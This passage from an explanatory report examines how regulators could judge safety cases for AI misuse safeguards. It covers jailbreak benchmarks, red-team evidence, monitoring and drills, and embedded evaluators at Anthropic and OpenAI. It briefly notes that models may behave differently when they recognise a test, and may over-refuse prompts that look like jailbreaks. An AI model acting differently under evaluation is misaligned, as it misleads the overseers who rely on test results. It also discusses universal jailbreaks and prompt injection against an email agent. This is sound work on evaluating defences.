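Timm and colleagues say that passing the standard doesn't show that a model is secure. The standard leaves out other jailbreaks and harms, and version 1.0 leaves attacks that adapt to the model's responses for later. Failing is more informative, because several companies already use publicly described defenses against these attacks, so a developer that fails could have done better. In FAR.AI's own tests, some models passed and others failed.

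In a safety case, a failure is a defeater for a claim that breaking the safeguards takes substantial resources, while a pass only removes one possible objection. The developer couldn't answer a failure by pointing to its account bans or later review, because the standard tests whether the answer reaches the user. The result also depends on the cutoff. FAR.AI's test counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than 75 percent of requests in a domain. A jailbreak that worked on 70 percent wouldn't count, but it would still give a novice who needed 60 answers about 42 of them at the first attempt.

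The third standard produces a score. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much worse a model behaves when someone uses known jailbreaks on it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, call the difference the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

NVR is the share of answers that don't violate the benchmark's safety rules. If a model scores 95 percent when asked directly and 80 percent under attack, the gap between the two scores is 15 points. A model that scores 60 percent and 58 percent has a gap of only 2 points, although it breaks the rules much more often in both conditions. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading the gap together with the baseline score and a measure of the model's usefulness, since a model that does nothing would break no safety rules.

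One study tested eight freely downloadable models on 264 harmful requests, spread evenly over 11 categories ranging from weapons to defamation. Across the 11 attacks in the results, unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, an average gap of 7.57 points. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models. If the overall average weights each model equally, the gap for the five larger models averaged roughly zero.

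Three of the larger models even gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. They may have been robust, but Maple and colleagues suggest they may instead have misunderstood the altered requests or refused because a prompt looked like a jailbreak. The AI judges that graded the answers also tended to mark safe ones as unsafe. A reviewer shouldn't treat a small gap between results with and without attacks as proof of strong safeguards until someone has distinguished between these explanations.

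Averaging causes another problem for a safety case. Suppose 10 of the 11 attacks never work on a model and the 11th always does. The model gives unsafe answers to about 9 percent of the attacked requests. A model on which every attack works about 9 percent of the time gets the same score. However, the first model has a universal jailbreak and the second may not. An attacker who finds the one working attack will keep using it, so the developer should report the success rate of the best attack alongside the average.

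The benchmark covers only single text messages and known kinds of attack, and its prompts are kept secret so that developers can't train on them. That makes it useful for comparing models or spotting a new version that is less resistant to attack. It can't show how much effort an attacker who adapts would need to break a model, and it doesn't test account checks, later review or the limits on an agent's tools.

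### Which arguments each one allows

The laws and standards that deal most directly with safeguards let the developer or a reviewer decide what counts as passing. Those that produce a number measure something narrower than the risk of harm.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for | Could a cost, monitoring or containment argument satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with a delay proposed for high-risk duties | Outcome: resilience suited to the risk | Yes, all three |
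| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | Process, plus disclosure to the regulator | Yes, with a safety margin |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | Any the developer publishes and follows |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure | Any the developer publishes and follows |
| June executive order | In effect, with voluntary participation | Test score for cyber capability | No, because it doesn't measure safeguards |
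| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines from December 31 | Process | Any the company's own standards allow |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Outcome, process and disclosure | Yes, if the verifier accepts it |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | Process | Yes, but the government must prove danger to block a model |
| Amodei's outline | Proposal | Process | Not settled |
| UK principles | Voluntary | Process | Cost and monitoring, mainly |
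| FAR.AI Minimal Standard | Voluntary | Test result | No, though a failure weakens a cost claim |
| MLCommons benchmark | Voluntary | Test score | No |

The email agent falls outside most of these laws and standards. The American laws and bills concern catastrophes, not harms like a leaked contract. A malicious message that reached 10,000 agents would meet the FRONTIER Act's damage threshold only if it cost each owner more than $100,000. The FAR.AI and MLCommons tests don't cover agents that act on a stranger's hidden instructions, and the UK principles are based on the assumption that the user is the attacker.

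Its developer would more often have to answer to ordinary law. The EU's data protection rules, for example, require anyone who handles personal data to protect it with security appropriate to the risk. A containment argument fits this duty well because the developer can show which data a hijacked agent could reach and where it could send it.

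## Which evidence regulators and auditors should accept

Most of these laws and standards leave a reviewer to decide which evidence is good enough. Some proposals for how to decide would require a developer to estimate the risk before release, while others would require passed tests, a structured argument or a proof.

### Four positions

Clymer, Weinbaum and their colleagues build their example safety case around a quantified risk estimate, and argue that red-team results alone "can be difficult to connect to real world decisions". For example, a board told that a jailbreak takes 40 hours still doesn't know whether to release the product. To produce an estimate, the developer must also state how many attackers it expects and how long they will persist, so a critic can challenge each figure. The researchers accept that the developer may not need a calculation if experts can easily see that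 jailbreaking the assistant takes longer than its answers would save.

A risk threshold can't settle much when experts' estimates of the risk differ 200-fold, as some did in the forecasting study. British safety regulation has another test, which Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI. The developer must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the next measure would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. Under this test, the public assistant's developer would have to list the safeguards it rejected and explain why. A reviewer can check such a list without knowing how many attacks to expect. But a very dangerous product could pass this test if every further safeguard were expensive, so the test also needs an upper limit on risk.

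FAR.AI's Timm and colleagues favor minimum defenses and tests. A developer can't argue its way past a failed test, and the test takes days rather than months and is the same for every company. But developers will prepare for a test they know is coming. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety arguments into fixed rules, because a safety case has to suit the particular system. They do see a use for industry standards on specific hazards, in which a risk assessment determines how much protection the developer must provide.

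Others, including Feakins and colleagues, want a structured argument that hostile reviewers can attack. So do Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0. Such an argument has the advantage of showing how classifiers, account checks, staff and response times depend on one another, whereas no single test covers them all.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that review is premature because AI companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to verify. Cotra wants the companies and outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence first. The paper is about people losing control of AI, where nobody has settled how to measure the danger. The objection is weaker for misuse, because red teams can at least measure how long a jailbreak takes.

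The strictest position is to refuse release where no guarantee exists. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of highly capable AI. Their reasoning also applies to misuse, because tests cover only the attacks somebody tried. David C takes a milder position on prompt injection, advising that some organizations may have to do without a language model.

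Nobody has a robustness guarantee for a general-purpose assistant, so a regulator who took the strict position would have to keep dangerous biology out of every public assistant. Students and doctors would lose useful answers, while attackers could still download other models. The position is still reasonable where one shared jailbreak could lead to thousands of deaths, and a regulator can apply it to one capability without banning the whole model.

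A reviewer can combine these positions by starting with minimum tests, because a failure can end the review before much work is done. A developer that passes should then submit a structured argument, with a risk estimate that shows whether the conclusion holds under pessimistic inputs. If the developer can't support a claim about cost, timely detection or limited harm, it should withhold the capability. The email agent's developer should also have to prove that the agent's interpreter and policy checks are correct, since such proofs are now realistic.

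### Safety cases and wishful thinking

In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. Many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

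Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favor. She wants engineers to look for ways it could be unsafe. An AI developer with a launch date faces the same temptation, and a year without a known attack on the public assistant could be as misleading as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying.

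This bias isn't unique to safety cases, since a developer can also choose tests it expects to pass. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to draw attention to what could go wrong. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) suggest that reviewers read a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. They may be right about the history, but a reviewer is still better off with a second document, whatever its title, written by someone whose job is to show that the assistant is dangerous.

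Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for justifying a release on the grounds that they found nothing wrong at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as a simulated bird strike are only one part of the safety argument. AI researchers often recommend safety cases because such cases have worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this reasoning fails unless AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They found that one published AI argument cited evidence directly for its claim of no new cyberattack risk but didn't explain why the evidence was sufficient. Such an argument risks becoming what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only rubber-stamps a decision.

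The criticism applies to the public assistant because its safety case starts after the model has learned dangerous biology. A case covering the model's whole life cycle would also address why that material was in the training data. Feakins and colleagues concede that developers can't remove all of it. Removing some would still limit what an attacker can obtain through a jailbreak.

However, AI developers have to rely on tests more than engine makers do. An engineer can predict much of an engine's behavior from its design, but nobody can predict from a model's training how it will respond to a new jailbreak. AI developers have also answered part of the criticism. The red team that Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors describe keeps working after release, and OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover training.

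The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. A good safety case does this, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also believed they were following an established method.

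### Making authors record their doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby introduced Assurance 2.0 in a 2020 manifesto. Anyone writing a safety case this way must state why each set of sub-claims is enough to establish the claim above it. The writer also records defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) in the case beside the claims they affect. The writer can refute a defeater with further evidence, change the claim, or accept the defeater as a remaining doubt and explain why it is tolerable. Refuted defeaters stay in the record, so a later reviewer can check whether the refutation still holds.

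Suppose the public assistant's developer claims that a novice needs at least 200 hours to get past the safeguards. The record might include these entries:

- The red team tested an older classifier. The developer repeats the test on the current one and refutes the defeater.
- A tester may have kept a better jailbreak to sell. The developer paid large bonuses but can't rule this out, so it accepts a remaining doubt.
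- A novice can use a jailbreak that somebody else found. This is correct, so the developer limits the claim to periods when no universal jailbreak is public or for sale, and adds a claim about how soon it would notice one.

The last entry is the most valuable, because a developer looking only for support might never have written it down.

Assurance 2.0 also requires authors to state how confident they are. They check whether the conclusion would follow if all the evidence were sound, judge how strongly each piece of evidence supports its claim, and ask whether the remaining doubts matter, individually or together.

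Small doubts about individual claims add up quickly. In the outline by Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors, 11 claims have no sub-claims beneath them. If a reviewer is 95 percent confident in each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all 11 are true is 57 percent. If no two claims can be false together, it is 45 percent. To be 95 percent confident that all 11 are true, the reviewer would need about 99.5 percent confidence in each. A false sub-claim won't always make the top claim false, since the developer may have left a wide safety margin, but the developer has to show that the margin is wide enough.

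### Nine kinds of evidence

The table applies these ideas to the evidence a reviewer is most likely to see. The renewal periods are judgments, and a regulator should shorten them if attacks improve faster.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Accept it if | Reject it if | Renew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team hours | Breaking the safeguards costs too much | Testers are at least as able as the expected attacker, and the report gives each one's time to success | Such an attacker gets through much faster, or a universal jailbreak becomes public | After three months, or when the model or safeguards change |
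| Cost estimates | Breaking them costs too much, for the kinds of attack tried | The method is public and assumes the cheapest procedure | Somebody finds a cheaper attack | After three months, or when prices or attack tools change |
| Clean test results | None alone, but they can answer a specific objection | The same test exposes a deliberately weakened version | The developer trained on the test, or the grader misses successes | With every new version |
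| Bounty records | An attack costs no more than a certain sum | The terms, prize and number of participants are public | A comparable jailbreak sells for less elsewhere | When the bounty closes or the system changes |
| Monitoring statistics | The developer will notice a break | They cover all traffic, and planted conversations show how many the monitor misses | Some traffic goes unmonitored, or outsiders keep finding breaks first | Every month |
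| Response drills | The developer will act in time | Drills are unannounced, use unfamiliar jailbreaks and include every failure | A real response takes longer than the case allows | After six months, or when staff or procedures change |
| Isolation tests | A break does limited harm | An auditor runs them on the live system | The agent gains a tool or permission, or the model can break the barrier | After every change |
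| Proofs | A break does limited harm, as far as the proved property goes | Outsiders have checked the specification and assumptions | An assumption turns out to be false | When the code, policy or hardware changes |
| Expert estimates | Quantities that nobody can measure, such as attempts per year | Experts answer separately, and the top claim survives the pessimistic answers | A trial contradicts them | With each new generation of models |

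Red-team hours are the most contested kind of evidence. If a tester breaks the assistant in 40 hours, the developer knows that a person of that skill needs at most 40 hours, since there may be a quicker way. Dollar estimates and bounties have the same limitation. The developer needs a lower bound on the time or money an attack takes, but all three measurements give only an upper bound.

A developer can use test results to support a claim about real attackers only if it shows that its testers are better than the attackers it expects. Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors require the tested safeguards to be no stronger than the deployed ones. Testers must be more competent on average than novices, with comparable resources and a strong incentive to succeed. The model must also behave in the test as it would after release, because a model that recognized the test and refused more often would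 make the safeguards look harder to break than they are.

A reviewer should accept red-team hours as evidence when the threat model is novices, because a developer can hire people who are much better than novices. The same hours shouldn't count for much against a government's hackers, since few companies could show that their testers were better. Reviewers can also use published dollar estimates to reject weak claims. If FAR.AI can find a universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, a developer can't claim that one costs $10,000.

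Clean test results get less credit in the table than developers usually give them. Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is an even chance that the safeguards are strong. Suppose also that strong safeguards pass a fixed list of old attacks 95 percent of the time and weak ones pass 70 percent of the time. A pass would then raise the reviewer's confidence from 50 to only 58 percent. If testers adapt their attacks, strong safeguards might pass 80 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. A pass would then raise confidence from 50 to 89 percent, even though strong safeguards fail this test more often.

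These percentages are invented, but a developer can estimate the important one, which is the chance of a clean result when the safeguards are weak. It can deliberately weaken the safeguards, for example by turning off a classifier, and have testers attack the weakened system without telling them about the change. If they report another clean result, the test was too easy to pass, and its results can't support a safety claim.

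A reviewer should insist on monitoring statistics from planted conversations, because the number of accounts a developer banned last month could rise if the monitor improved or if more people attacked. Drills are better evidence, but they go out of date as people change jobs. A team that stopped a simulated attack in March may have lost its two best investigators by September.

A proof about the email agent's interpreter can remain valid for years, so a developer may keep citing it after a new tool has made the proved property less important. Each time the developer cites it, the reviewer should check that the property still covers the harm in the top claim.

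Expert estimates are the hardest evidence to judge, since the risk calculation requires them. A different kind of risk report shows how they go wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a staff survey of how people used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

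METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it. If METR had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, it would probably have disagreed. A regulator in this position should send the case back and ask for better evidence, since a correct conclusion doesn't show that the developer's method will work next time.

### Who does the testing

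The way testers are paid can distort the result. Suppose a tester earns $100 an hour on a 40-hour contract that ends with the first jailbreak. Reporting one after three hours would cost the tester $3,700, so the developer may get an inflated estimate of how long a jailbreak takes. Paying for the full 40 hours, with a bonus for early success, removes this problem. Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors want testers to try to raise the risk estimate as far as they can, but a testing company that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to keep it low.

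OpenAI says outside assessment protects it against "self-confirmation", a concern close to Leveson's. But outside testers can assess only what they are allowed to see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures (such as whether monitors cover every deployment) as on its model. A tester with an ordinary account could not have discovered that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, but someone inside the company might have.

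Testers also need the right to publish. Cotra argues that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the company, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, so a reviewer could let the developer redact the technique, but not how long the attack took, how many attempts failed, what kind of request it unlocked or when it was fixed.

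### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

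OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise.

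| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited to each assessment; Transluce gets a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who aren't pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
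| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, which can include the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

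The rule on employees' statements could matter most. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee said in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for two weeks. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't get the logs, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement and how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumors, but it would work better if the assessor automatically got access to the relevant records when OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

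Under OpenAI's terms, Transluce can take a dispute to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee receives the full, unredacted report. A regulator should copy this arrangement. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused. The pilots are short, however, at six weeks for Transluce and four months for the six-person team in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

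Anthropic's terms look stronger, but METR's first large report from inside the company was heavily redacted. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help competitors.

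For that report, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. The redaction categories it announced in October are narrower, but only a later report can show whether readers get to see more evidence under them. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Access to unpublished material still made a difference. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version that METR read put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had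 already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had less reason to suspect this.

Evaluators' independence depends partly on their financial ties to the company they evaluate. Anthropic says they shouldn't own equity in it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its 11-week assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is accepting only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. These arrangements avoid an obvious conflict of interest, but only organizations with other funding can afford them.

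Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its work resembles a contractor's, and a reviewer should treat it as internal testing. The consulting firm Accenture will test safeguards at Anthropic, among other things. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping customers deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in the products it evaluates. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. Developers could pay into a common fund that a regulator uses to hire evaluators, so that no company chooses its own.

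These programs don't yet provide much evidence about the public assistant. METR's report on Anthropic concerns the speed of AI research, and OpenAI's initial assessments cover models during training and internal use. The closest match is a planned METR exercise to test OpenAI's monitoring. Developers will probably cite their embedded evaluators in safety cases anyway, and a reviewer should ask which claim the evaluators tested. If a developer has redacted the evidence for a conclusion, the reviewer should treat that conclusion only as an expert estimate until a regulator has read the unredacted evidence.
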